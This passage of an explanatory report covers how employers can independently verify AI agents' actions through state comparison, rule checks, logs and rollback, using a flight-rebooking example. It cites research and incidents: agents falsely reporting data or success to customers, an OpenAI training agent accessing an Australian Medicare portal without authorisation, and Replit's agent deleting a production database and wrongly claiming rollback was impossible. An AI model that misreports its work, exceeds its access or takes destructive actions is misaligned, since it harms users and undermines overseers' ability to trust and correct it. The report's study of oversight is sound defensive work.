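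With the Monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell for all four agents, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 percentage points. The Monitor was a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised, so its advice may explain part of the gain. A company that already uses the best available model for its agent may benefit less.

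The Monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs it never intervened, because it acts only after an error and there was none. The code couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows is correct for the rows the agent received, so the false revenue figure would pass.

Rodrigues and colleagues also tested a separate checker, using the same model that designed the part. It let through 4 silent failures in 156 attempts, about as few as the rule that the agent must measure before claiming success. But it held back 11 correct parts, and the setup produced no more correct parts than a single attempt did. For these tasks, making the agent look at its own measurements was simpler and worked better.

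### When the service leaves something out

In the experiments on tool failures, researchers made the tools fail on purpose. Real services can also return incomplete results with no sign that anything is missing, and an honest agent will then unknowingly give its user an incomplete report.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such gaps in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. Information can be lost in a database's API or in the wrapper, a small program that presents the API to the agent as a tool. The researchers searched documentation for likely gaps in 15 databases, wrote 198 test cases to trigger them, and had an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite carry out the tests.

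They confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, and only a few came from the agent misreading a complete result. Some of the missing information was visible on the website. For example, AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its site how likely a peptide is to damage red blood cells, but its API omits the figure. An agent could therefore report everything it received about a peptide without mentioning that risk.

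A limit on the number of results can cause a similar error. The API of EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, caps what it returns, and the agent treated the capped list as complete. Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually told the user when a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

The researchers aimed their test cases at suspected gaps, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of calls to scientific databases go wrong. They used one agent and one platform, and language models helped find the candidates, though two of the researchers checked the outcomes by hand. The audit does show that the fault often lies in software that a better model or a stricter instruction wouldn't change.

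Rereading the same API wouldn't help the agent either. Singh and colleagues want services to state in machine-readable form what their APIs leave out. In the rebooking log, the fare search returns `"results":41`, which could mean that the airline has 41 flights that day or that its API returns at most 41. If the airline included the total number of flights in the response, the agent could tell the employee when it had seen only some of them.

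## How can background actions be checked without relying on the agent?

The airline keeps its own record of the employee's booking, regardless of what the agent writes in its email. Ordinary software can read that record before and after the agent runs and compare the two versions. The check is independent only if the agent doesn't choose what to compare, supply the values or judge the result.

### Comparing the records before and after

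The check has four steps:

1. Before the run, the employer's software stores the postconditions and a list of the changes the agent may make. Someone who wrote them afterwards might fit them to what the agent had done. When the employee approves a flight, the software adds that flight to the postconditions before the ticket changes.
2. The software takes a snapshot of every record the task could affect, which here means the airline's, the hotel's and the card company's.
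3. After the run, it reads the same records through a separate path. It uses its own read-only credential and calls the services directly, so a fault in the agent's tools can't distort both the work and the check.
4. It tests the postconditions and then lists every other difference between the snapshots.

Treat each change as a field together with its new value. If *R* is the set of changes the task requires, *P* the set it permits and *D* the set the software finds, the run passes when

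*R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *P*.

The left half means that everything required has happened, and the right half means that nothing else has. Checking the goal alone tests only the left half.

| Field and source | Before | After | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to Madrid (airline) | Tuesday, 7:10 | Wednesday, 6:35 | The flight she approved | Pass |
| Valid outbound tickets (airline) | 1 | 1 | Exactly one | Pass |
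| Return flight (airline) | Thursday, 18:40 | Thursday, 18:40 | No change | Pass |
| Checked bag (airline) | Included | Not included | No change | Flagged |
| Contact for delays (airline) | Her mobile number | A mailbox belonging to the agent's account | No change | Flagged |
| Charge for the change (card company) | None | $90 | One charge of $90 | Pass |
| Room (hotel) | From Tuesday night | From Tuesday night | No change | Pass |

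She has one valid ticket for the right day at the price she approved, so a check of the goal would pass. The before-and-after display showed her the missing bag, but the new contact address is a separate fault. It could arise if the airline's API replaces a passenger's contact details with those of whichever account makes a change. If the airline then cancels the 6:35 flight overnight, the warning will go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The comparison catches this change because it covers the whole record, including fields that a designer choosing rows for a display would be unlikely to think of.

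Comparing the snapshots can't reveal what the airline's API leaves out, because both would have the same gap. The record of the charge therefore comes from the card company.

This check will also flag harmless changes. The airline may assign a gate between the two readings, or the list of permitted changes may be too short. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes such a case from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service test. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The agent refused but offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The benchmark counted only an unchanged database as correct, so it would have marked the purchase as a failure. The agent got full marks only because the simulation ended before it could book. An employer should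 therefore have a person judge each unexpected change instead of automatically counting it as an error.

### Correct results from runs that broke the rules

Two runs can leave identical booking records even though only one followed the rules. In the first, an employee approves a Wednesday flight at 14:19 and the agent changes her ticket a minute later. In the second, the agent changes the ticket at 14:05 but doesn't get her approval until 14:19.

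Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but contains a violation along the way. They tested three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. A successful run counted as clean only if it met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
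- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- It did what it said it had done.
- The prices, times and other data it gave the customer matched the tools' results.
- It respected the wishes the customer had expressed.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Area | Successful runs | Clean successful runs | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
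| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A company that chose a model by its success rate on retail tasks would prefer Mistral's to Kimi, although Kimi had more clean successes. The gap between successes and clean successes is more serious over repeated attempts. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% cleanly in all four.

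The 27–78% of successes includes more kinds of violation than breaking a required procedure. Only the first condition covers forbidden actions and decisions, which made up 24–35% of the violations in the airline tasks, depending on the model. Many of the other violations were false statements to the customer, which no database check could reveal.

In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the right flights and left the database exactly as the benchmark required. But it had told him his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 23:00. He had also asked for his refund on a travel certificate, and when the airline's system rejected the certificate, Kimi used his gift card without asking him.

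In another run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5's lookup returned "regular", but it still described her as a "Gold member" in its summary for a human colleague. GPT-5 changed no data, so it got full marks, but a colleague who relied on the summary could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

GPT-5 also judged the violations, including its own. For each run it received the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and it had to name the turn in which each violation occurred. To check its findings of unnecessary calls and forbidden actions, the researchers used code to compare the agent's calls with the expected ones, which confirmed 215 of 238 findings. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings of other kinds. The researchers then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5 on 124.

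GPT-5 did far better than the judges in Advani's tests of false success, perhaps because it had the policy in front of it and answered narrower questions. But these checks mainly cover violations that GPT-5 reported, so they reveal little about those it missed. Every violation also counts the same, whether the agent charged the wrong card or left a question unanswered. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they create, which a company would need to do before acting on such a figure.

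### Checking a run against its instructions

An agent's instructions already contain many of the conditions that a company might otherwise write itself to check the agent. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a program that uses a language model to turn those instructions into rules and then to look for violations in the record of a run. The rules cover what the agent tells the user, the order of its steps, the sequences of calls it must avoid and the arguments it may use. AgentPex extracts only rules that the instructions state explicitly, but it also predicts which calls the task should need. For τ²-bench's airline domain, it found 68 rules about output and 36 about order.

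In one run, a customer suspected that some of her seven reservations clashed. The agent found the clashes and cancelled the two reservations she chose. The benchmark gave it a perfect score, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. AgentPex found that the agent had never reread the reservations to confirm the cancellations, and that it had broken its instructions against subjective comments by saying, for example, that the itinerary "now makes more sense".

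The score of 85 came from the remarks. AgentPex takes a weighted average of its separate scores but caps the total at the lowest score in a critical category, and the output rules are critical. Skipping the rereading, which could hide a failed cancellation, didn't lower the total further. A company should therefore look at the individual violations before relying on the score.

Sharma and colleagues examined 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. Of 58 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Many violations were trivial. Sonnet's most common one, found in 128 of its 140 runs, was messaging the customer and making a tool call at the same time. Others could do real harm. In 30 cases Sonnet didn't reread a record after changing it, and in 7 cases o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity.

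The researchers checked 13 reported violations of the output rules by hand and found no false alarms, though that is a small sample. The rules worked less well for finding failed tasks, since the output score fell below 65 in only 48% of the runs that ended in the wrong state. Sharma and colleagues explain that errors in a database often don't show in the record of a run. Comparing states finds the wrong ticket and checking against the rules finds the late approval, so a company needs both checks.

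Ordinary code can check many rules without a language model. For example, it can confirm that the approval came before the change and was for the same held seat. A model is useful for questions of meaning, such as whether the agent promised the employee a refund that the fare conditions don't allow.

### What the record has to contain

None of these checks works without a good record of the run. For the call that changed the employee's ticket, it should contain at least six items:

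| Item | Entry | What an investigator can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Staff number 40718 | Who wanted the change |
| Acting identity | The travel agent program, on her behalf | Whether she or the agent made it |
| Operation and arguments | `change_booking`, `XK4T9P`, `hld_7c21` | Whether this was the flight she approved |
| Response | Confirmed, $90 charged | Whether the agent reported the result correctly |
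| Time | 14:20:07 | Whether her approval came first |
| Rule applied | "International trips need approval", version 12; approved at 14:19:48 | Why the software let the call through |

The second entry is reliable only if the agent's credential names both. The version number matters because the company may change its rule before anyone investigates.

The record should also include the agent's messages. Cao and colleagues could detect the wrong departure time only because they had a record, in order, of what the agent read, changed and told the customer.

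### Who keeps the log

The company that runs the agent and the service that receives its calls can each keep a record of those calls. The service can also return a digitally signed receipt showing the request and its result.

| Record | What it is evidence of | What it can't show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's log | What the user asked, which calls the agent made, what came back | That the service did what it reported | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the log's storage |
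| The service's log | Which requests arrived, under which credential, and what they changed | What the user wanted or approved | The service |
| A signed receipt | That the holder of the service's key confirmed this result for this request | That the confirmation was true | Nobody without the key, unless the alteration goes unchecked |

The employer can have the gateway log the agent's actions and store the log where the agent has no access.

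The two logs are more useful when compared. If the airline's log has a change to the booking that is missing from the employer's log, someone may have used the agent's credential outside the gateway. If the employer's log has a call that the airline never received, the agent may have reported a success that didn't happen.

A receipt is most useful in a dispute. If the airline later signed a different version, the employer would still hold the first, and the two would contradict each other. But a receipt is still valid if the airline signs "confirmed" and then fails to store the booking, so the software also has to read the booking itself. A missing receipt proves little, because a party may withhold one that would embarrass it.

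Logs can have some protection against tampering. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The log's owner could recalculate the whole chain to hide a change, so somebody outside the company has to hold a recent hash.

### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

A detailed log is useful only if someone examines it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*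 (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Australian time | What happened | Who was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident internally | OpenAI's security team, in a review of past runs |
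| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | Nobody that day |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, finds the email | Its security team, in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | The same team |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it. In August it was able to reconstruct the run from its records, but it had started the review only after the July break-in at Hugging Face. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits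 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and to monitor its models more closely during training.

The Australian government didn't notice the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its investigation would also examine why its systems didn't detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government effectively depended on OpenAI's log and on OpenAI's willingness to share its contents.

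OpenAI's accounts of that log also differ. In the email of 10 September, it reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials. In the later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, it said that the model had run commands, written files and retrieved credentials. Both times, it said that the model hadn't accessed patients' records. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an outsider can't tell without the log.

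*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither side had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September. Archived code showed that the website sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. Martin suggests that the agent may have only followed the site's directions, and that the files it "wrote" may have been chart images, which the portal had long generated on request. OpenAI's email is evidence against this harmless explanation, because it describes a way to make the server carry out instructions and a small test file that the model created and read back.

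The chart images also show why the agency might have struggled to detect the access by comparing states. Reading a public statistics site shouldn't add files to it, but this site gained an image with every chart. A rule against new files would therefore have raised constant alarms. The agency would have needed a narrower rule, such as one that allows new files only if they are images in the temporary folder.

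OpenAI couldn't compare the state of someone else's server, but it could have checked the run against the instruction to use published statistics. That check might have flagged the commands in June. Martin also reports that the research lab Transluce examined a third party's public records and found agents attacking other websites in May and June, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Those agents also had ordinary research tasks.

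### Cost, delay and privacy

Comparing states takes only a few extra API calls. Checking a run with AgentPex took about nine calls to a small language model and cost about $0.019, so an employer with 10,000 runs a day would pay roughly $190. OpenAI's review of its training covered billions of runs, and each billion would cost $19 million at the same price. The company could instead check every run with cheap code, for example to flag commands sent to outside servers, and have a model examine the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest.

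Checking actions afterward isn't necessarily cheaper than checking them as they happen. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents.

Reading the results also takes staff time. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop paying attention if every stylistic slip is listed alongside a skipped identity check. An employer could have the software report serious violations individually and the rest as a weekly count.

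AgentPex took 139 seconds per run, which is too long to delay every confirmation email. The software can compare the booking in seconds before the email goes out and run the slower check afterwards. A refund may take a week to arrive, so its postcondition needs a deadline, such as "the card company shows the refund within seven working days", and the software should check again on that day. If the airline's records update slowly, the software should also reread them before it raises an alarm.

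Privacy is a harder problem, because the comparison finds unexpected changes only if it reads fields that the task doesn't need. A snapshot of the employee's booking might include her passport number and a request for a wheelchair. The software can store only a hash of each such field, which shows whether the field changed without revealing its content. An ordinary hash isn't enough for a field with few possible values, since anyone could hash "wheelchair" and compare the result, so the hash should also depend on a secret key. The employer still has to decide who may read the log and when to delete it. A short retention period protects the employee better, but it would have prevented OpenAI's review, which went back to November 2025.

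### When the service offers nothing to read

Some APIs accept a change but provide no way to read the result. Another organisation may then be able to confirm part of it. If an agent pays an airline $90 for an employee's flight and emails her to report it, the card company can confirm that the airline took $90, but not for which flight. The airline's own confirmation, sent directly to the employee, is better evidence than the agent's email, provided that the agent can't edit her inbox.

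She can also check a booking herself if the airline has a website or an app. Simulated customers could check for themselves in Advani's telecom tasks, where false success was rare. Opening one booking takes her a minute, but nobody will do that for hundreds of changes a day.

A task that only reads information makes no changes that can be checked afterward. If the agent reports the cheapest fare, the software can repeat the search through a separate path and see whether the results match, though they may differ if prices have changed in the meantime.

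If none of this is possible, the software should mark the result "not checked" in the confirmation. An employer that sends many bookings to the same airline can also use its contract to require the airline to provide either a way to read bookings back or a signed receipt.

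## What can be undone when an error is found afterwards?

A check after the fact protects the employee only while someone can still repair the errors it finds. Comparing her records after the rebooking revealed a missing bag and a changed contact address. The employer's software can fully correct the contact error by writing her mobile number back into the booking. But restoring the number won't get her to Madrid if the airline has already cancelled the 6:35 flight and sent its warning to the wrong mailbox.

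Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting agents act first and having people validate the results afterwards. They argue that a person can judge an outcome more easily than proposed code, though they concede that for an audit report the process may matter more than the outcome. Some actions will be wrong, so the proposal needs an undo function. Where undo is impossible, it needs "damage confinement", a limit on the harm an action can do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to her bank account.

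### Three kinds of action

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether their effects can be erased or offset later. Software can completely erase the effect of a reversible action, for example by clearing an unsent draft. A compensable action has a lasting effect that a later action can offset, as when a cancellation notice follows a mistaken announcement. The effect of an irreversible action can be neither erased nor offset.

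Fewer changes can be reversed exactly than one might expect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A change to a passenger's phone number in an airline's records meets all three until the airline sends its first message to the wrong number.

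| Call | Kind | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read the booking, read the policy, search fares | Nothing to undo | None needed |
| Hold a fare | Reversible | Release the seat, or let the hold expire |
| Change the booking | Compensable until departure | Buy a Tuesday ticket again, if there is one; the $300 for Wednesday is lost |
| Email the traveller | Irreversible once she has read it | Send a correction |

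Even the hold is only reversible from her side. While it lasted, another traveller may have found the flight full and booked elsewhere.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted such labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115 in the strictest class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. The labels are debatable, since Sufi's AI-assisted review of 148 tools matched the draft for only 75 and was stricter for 67. MCP's own labels can mark a tool as destructive, but they can't indicate that another tool would compensate for its effects.

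### Keeping a way back

The easiest repair is to stop an action before it takes effect. Drafts and holds do this, as does delayed sending, which keeps a message in an outbox until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a separate copy and keeps all outgoing actions in such an outbox. It checks the whole task before releasing anything, and discards the copy and the messages if the check fails. Restoring local state took a median of 4 milliseconds, but the system can't recall a message after releasing it.

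Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested a similar gate on 1,000 emails. The gate stopped all 500 that should not have gone out and released the 500 valid ones. That result depends on someone having correctly classified email as irreversible, because the gate lets reversible actions through at once.

If a change can't be delayed, the software needs to save a copy of what it will change before acting. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database. Nothing can reconstruct the data afterwards, so the tool saves the tables and rows before deleting them and keeps a script that would restore them.

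Patil and colleagues offer two ways to undo an action, one that relies on a saved state and one that uses fewer resources. With versioning, the database keeps a change provisional until the user confirms it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but can make other users wait. With reversal, a language model writes the opposite operation. For example, it would undo sending a Slack message by deleting it, but a delete command with the wrong count would remove other messages too. Their system can therefore test an undo operation on a small copy first. They do not measure how often the undo operations work.

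A compensating action undoes an earlier one, as `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight`. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an addition to MCP that would let a service name the compensating action for each tool. The paper's software logs every call. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally cancels the completed steps in reverse order, using the confirmation numbers in the log. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends email, so an employer should have the software report calls to tools without a compensating action to a person.

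### When the confirmation gets lost

If a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a retry can charge the customer twice. The standard remedy is a request identifier, a unique code that the client attaches to the request and the server stores with the result. If the same code arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of charging again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, in which the server made the change but its confirmation never arrived. When the software simply repeated the call, 58% of runs produced a duplicate effect. Counting only tasks that the models could complete when no fault occurred, 21% ended correctly.

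Attaching request identifiers raised this to only 33%, because only three of the 12 services recognised them. After the researchers added support to all 12, the figure rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. An employer can't add that support to an airline's API itself, so it should ask whether the API accepts request identifiers before letting an agent spend money through it.

The client also has to choose the codes sensibly. Sah and colleagues computed them from the task, the tool and the arguments. If an agent deliberately made two identical purchases in one task, both would get the same code, so the server would ignore the second.

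On four of the tasks, they could also interrupt the change at different moments:

| What the software did after the fault | Fault before the change | Fault halfway | Confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeated it with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Checked the state first | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The percentages are again correct recoveries among tasks the models could otherwise complete. The researchers added the last method after their main study, and its 26% comes entirely from one task, in which the agent was replacing an online service with a new version. The software detected that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to direct traffic to it. Checking the state helps only if the agent is also allowed to make the repair. In another task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and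 the software could not remove it.

### Repairing a half-finished rebooking

Suppose the call that changes the employee's ticket times out at 14:20. Behind that single call, the airline has to cancel the old ticket, charge $90 and issue a new one. If none of this happened, the agent can repeat the call. If all of it happened, there is nothing to repair. The bad case is that the airline has cancelled Tuesday's ticket and taken the money but issued nothing. A safe order of steps would be:

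1. Keep the confirmation email in the outbox, and don't repeat the change.
2. Read the booking from the airline and the charge from the card company, to establish which case this is.
3. Secure the Wednesday seat. The hold expires at 18:00, so the software extends it or places a new one.
4. Ask the airline to issue the missing ticket against the payment it already has. If it does, skip to step 7.
5. If it can't, have it reinstate the Tuesday ticket. That flight still gets her to the meeting, and her hotel room is booked from Tuesday night.
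6. Once she has a valid ticket, claim back the $90 and release the Wednesday seat.
7. Compare all the records again, then send her an email about what happened.

The order protects whatever she could lose for good, such as a seat that may be gone a minute after it goes back on sale. The refund can wait a week. The order also follows the usual rule of undoing later steps before earlier ones, since the change depended on the hold. Steps 4 and 5 may need a phone call, because an airline's API may not have an operation for either.

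### Recovery rates and costs

Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a customer-service test with GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Their system, which combines retries, compensation and delayed release, finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 0% to 7% for six of the other methods. Returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well, with 16 of 30. But a checkpoint restores only the agent's memory, so it can't retract an email. The 30% failure rate is deliberately harsh, and services in ordinary use should fail far less often.

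Perera and colleagues tested a group booking in which the third passenger's flight always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With their software, Gemini 2.5 Flash fully undid the bookings in two of three runs and took 74 seconds on average. An ordinary agent using the same model did so in none of three runs and took 18 seconds on average. With GPT-5.4, neither setup succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee that the bookings will be fully undone.

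*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a tool failed late in a task, repeating only the interrupted turn used about 20% less energy per completed goal than restarting the task. There was no clear difference after early failures.

Yang and colleagues tested a screen agent with a rollback window that lists in advance which steps can and can't be restored. Rollback restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, and the system as a whole took about 2.2 times as long as a plain screen agent. In a separate study with 37 people, 11 used rollback at least once, compared with 2 when they supervised the agent through a chat window. Most of those rollbacks came in tasks where participants hadn't been asked to use it, so some users evidently want rollback when they can see it.

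### The agent that ruled out a rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In another post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. He then found that "the rollback did work".

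Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one the live application uses, and called this "unacceptable". According to NDTV, he also said that Replit keeps backups, that users can restore them with one click, and that the company would refund Lemkin and investigate. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which is consistent with his own post only if "manually" means that he started the rollback himself.

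Neither man's statement explains why the agent was wrong. Lemkin thought that it had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options, according to Fortune. Either way, a user who is wrongly told that data is permanently lost may not try to recover it, just as she would leave an error in place if the agent had falsely reported success. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have rebuilt by hand data that one click could restore.

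Recovery therefore has to work without the agent. The user needs a list of restore points taken directly from the storage system and a button that starts the restoration. The agent's credential shouldn't allow it to delete the backups. Somebody should also test the backups by restoring one now and then, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Masad announced improvements to rollback and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation matters more, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it.

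### What others did in the meantime

A rollback can destroy good work. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback function also reverts the user's own edits. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the problem with files that a colleague had edited after the agent. Restoring the old copy removed both the agent's error and the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the two had changed different paragraphs, but left the decision open when their edits overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had added also deleted a row that someone had since entered, and the result looked exactly like a perfect restoration.

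For the employee's booking, the software should restore only the fields that the agent changed, and only if they still hold the agent's values. If she has since entered a new phone number, the software should leave it alone.

Correcting an error does not reverse what others have already done because of it. Suppose the agent had moved her flight to the wrong Wednesday and the error stood for three hours. The hotel's program might have cancelled her room, and a colleague in Madrid might have postponed the meeting. Correcting the ticket would not restore the room or the meeting date. Mohammadi and colleagues' system can make other agents wait until a booking is final, but only if they run under that system. The airline and everyone else outside it see the booking immediately.

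*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. With these links, the employer could look up which messages and bookings relied on the wrong date and correct each one. The practice isn't common yet. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

Repairs also get more expensive with time. The employee can add a bag online tonight, but at the airport she may pay more, and after departure her only option is to buy new clothes in Madrid. The employer should therefore schedule each check before repairs become expensive. If a ticket can be cancelled for free until midnight, for example, a review the next morning is too late.

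## How much trust is needed before a task is handed over?

An employee could rebook a flight herself in about twenty minutes. Before she gives the job to an agent, she has to judge how often the agent makes mistakes and whether anyone would notice them in time to fix them.

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, calls a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A person with calibrated trust relies on an agent as far as its reliability on the task justifies. Someone who trusts a booking agent too much may accept a ticket for the wrong day, while someone who trusts it too little may spend twenty minutes on a booking it would have made correctly. Trust has to be calibrated for each kind of task, because an agent that handles domestic flights well may be poor at trips that need a visa.

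Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and He and colleagues warn against treating either as a direct measure of the other. An employee in a hurry may rely on an agent she distrusts, and that reliance exposes her to its mistakes.

### A rule for one task

On average, delegating a task pays when

*V* > *C* + *e* × *m* × *L*,

where *V* is the value of the time saved, *C* the cost of checking the result, *e* the agent's error rate, *m* the share of errors that the check misses, and *L* the loss from a missed error.

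Suppose the agent saves the employee $15 worth of time, checking its work costs $2, and it makes a serious error in 5% of rebookings. A missed error costs $400, for a new ticket and a lost morning. The table shows how the result depends on the check.

| Share of errors caught | Cost of checking | Expected loss from missed errors | Result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no check | $0 | $20 | Loss of $5 |
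| 20% | $2 | $16 | Loss of $3 |
| 35% | $2 | $13 | Break-even |
| 60% | $2 | $8 | Gain of $5 |

The agent is the same in every row. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. If the employee caught errors at that rate, she would gain less than a dollar per rebooking.

As an agent makes fewer errors, a weak check stops being worth its cost. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss without any check is $4. A $2 check that catches 60% of errors prevents $2.40 of that loss, a net saving of 40 cents. If the same check caught only 20% of errors, it would prevent 80 cents of loss and cost more than it saved.

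The rule leaves out several costs. Errors that the check catches still need repair, and if each repair costs $50, the gain in the last row falls from $5 to $3.50. She also spends time describing the task, and the check will sometimes raise a false alarm. On the other hand, the gain is larger if mistakes can be undone cheaply, because that reduces *L*. The savings and the harm may also fall on different people, since the employer saves the $15 but the employee is left at the airport with the wrong ticket.

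Rare disasters are a bigger omission. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100,000 loss adds $10 to the expected cost of each task, turning the $5 gain into a $5 loss. The employee could rebook flights for the rest of her career without seeing such a disaster. An average is also the wrong guide to a loss that a company might not survive. Enforced limits on what the agent can do are more useful here than a better estimate of its error rate, because they work even if the estimate is wrong.

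### Fifty steps at 99% reliability

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Rebooking flights for a team of 12, at six calls per person, takes 72 calls, and the agent has about a 48% chance of getting them all right. To have a 99% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, it would need to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

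Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and real tasks often violate this. The agent can recover from some errors, such as entering a past date that the airline's server rejects, so it doesn't need to get every step right the first time. Other errors carry over into later steps. An agent that picks the wrong Wednesday at the start will search for, hold and buy a flight on the wrong day, even if it does each of those steps correctly.

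An experiment by He and colleagues with an agent that plans before it acts shows that the result can depend heavily on the plan. The agent reached the correct result in 66.7% of cases with the best plans, 59% with middling ones and 1.8% with the worst. The comparison exaggerates the plan's effect, because most of the worst plans came from a single currency task.

If errors cluster, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right can complete far more of its tasks correctly than the 61% expected when errors are independent. For example, if it makes no mistakes in 99 tasks out of 100 and gets every step wrong in the hundredth, it completes 99% of its tasks correctly. But many tasks can fail for the same reason. If an agent reads 10/12 as 12 October when the staff mean 10 December, it will send everyone travelling that day to the airport two months early. Employers should therefore measure how often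 whole tasks succeed and check whether failures share a cause.

### What a time horizon can tell a user

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of success on whole tasks and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people complete most of its more than a hundred tasks, and METR uses the time they need as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

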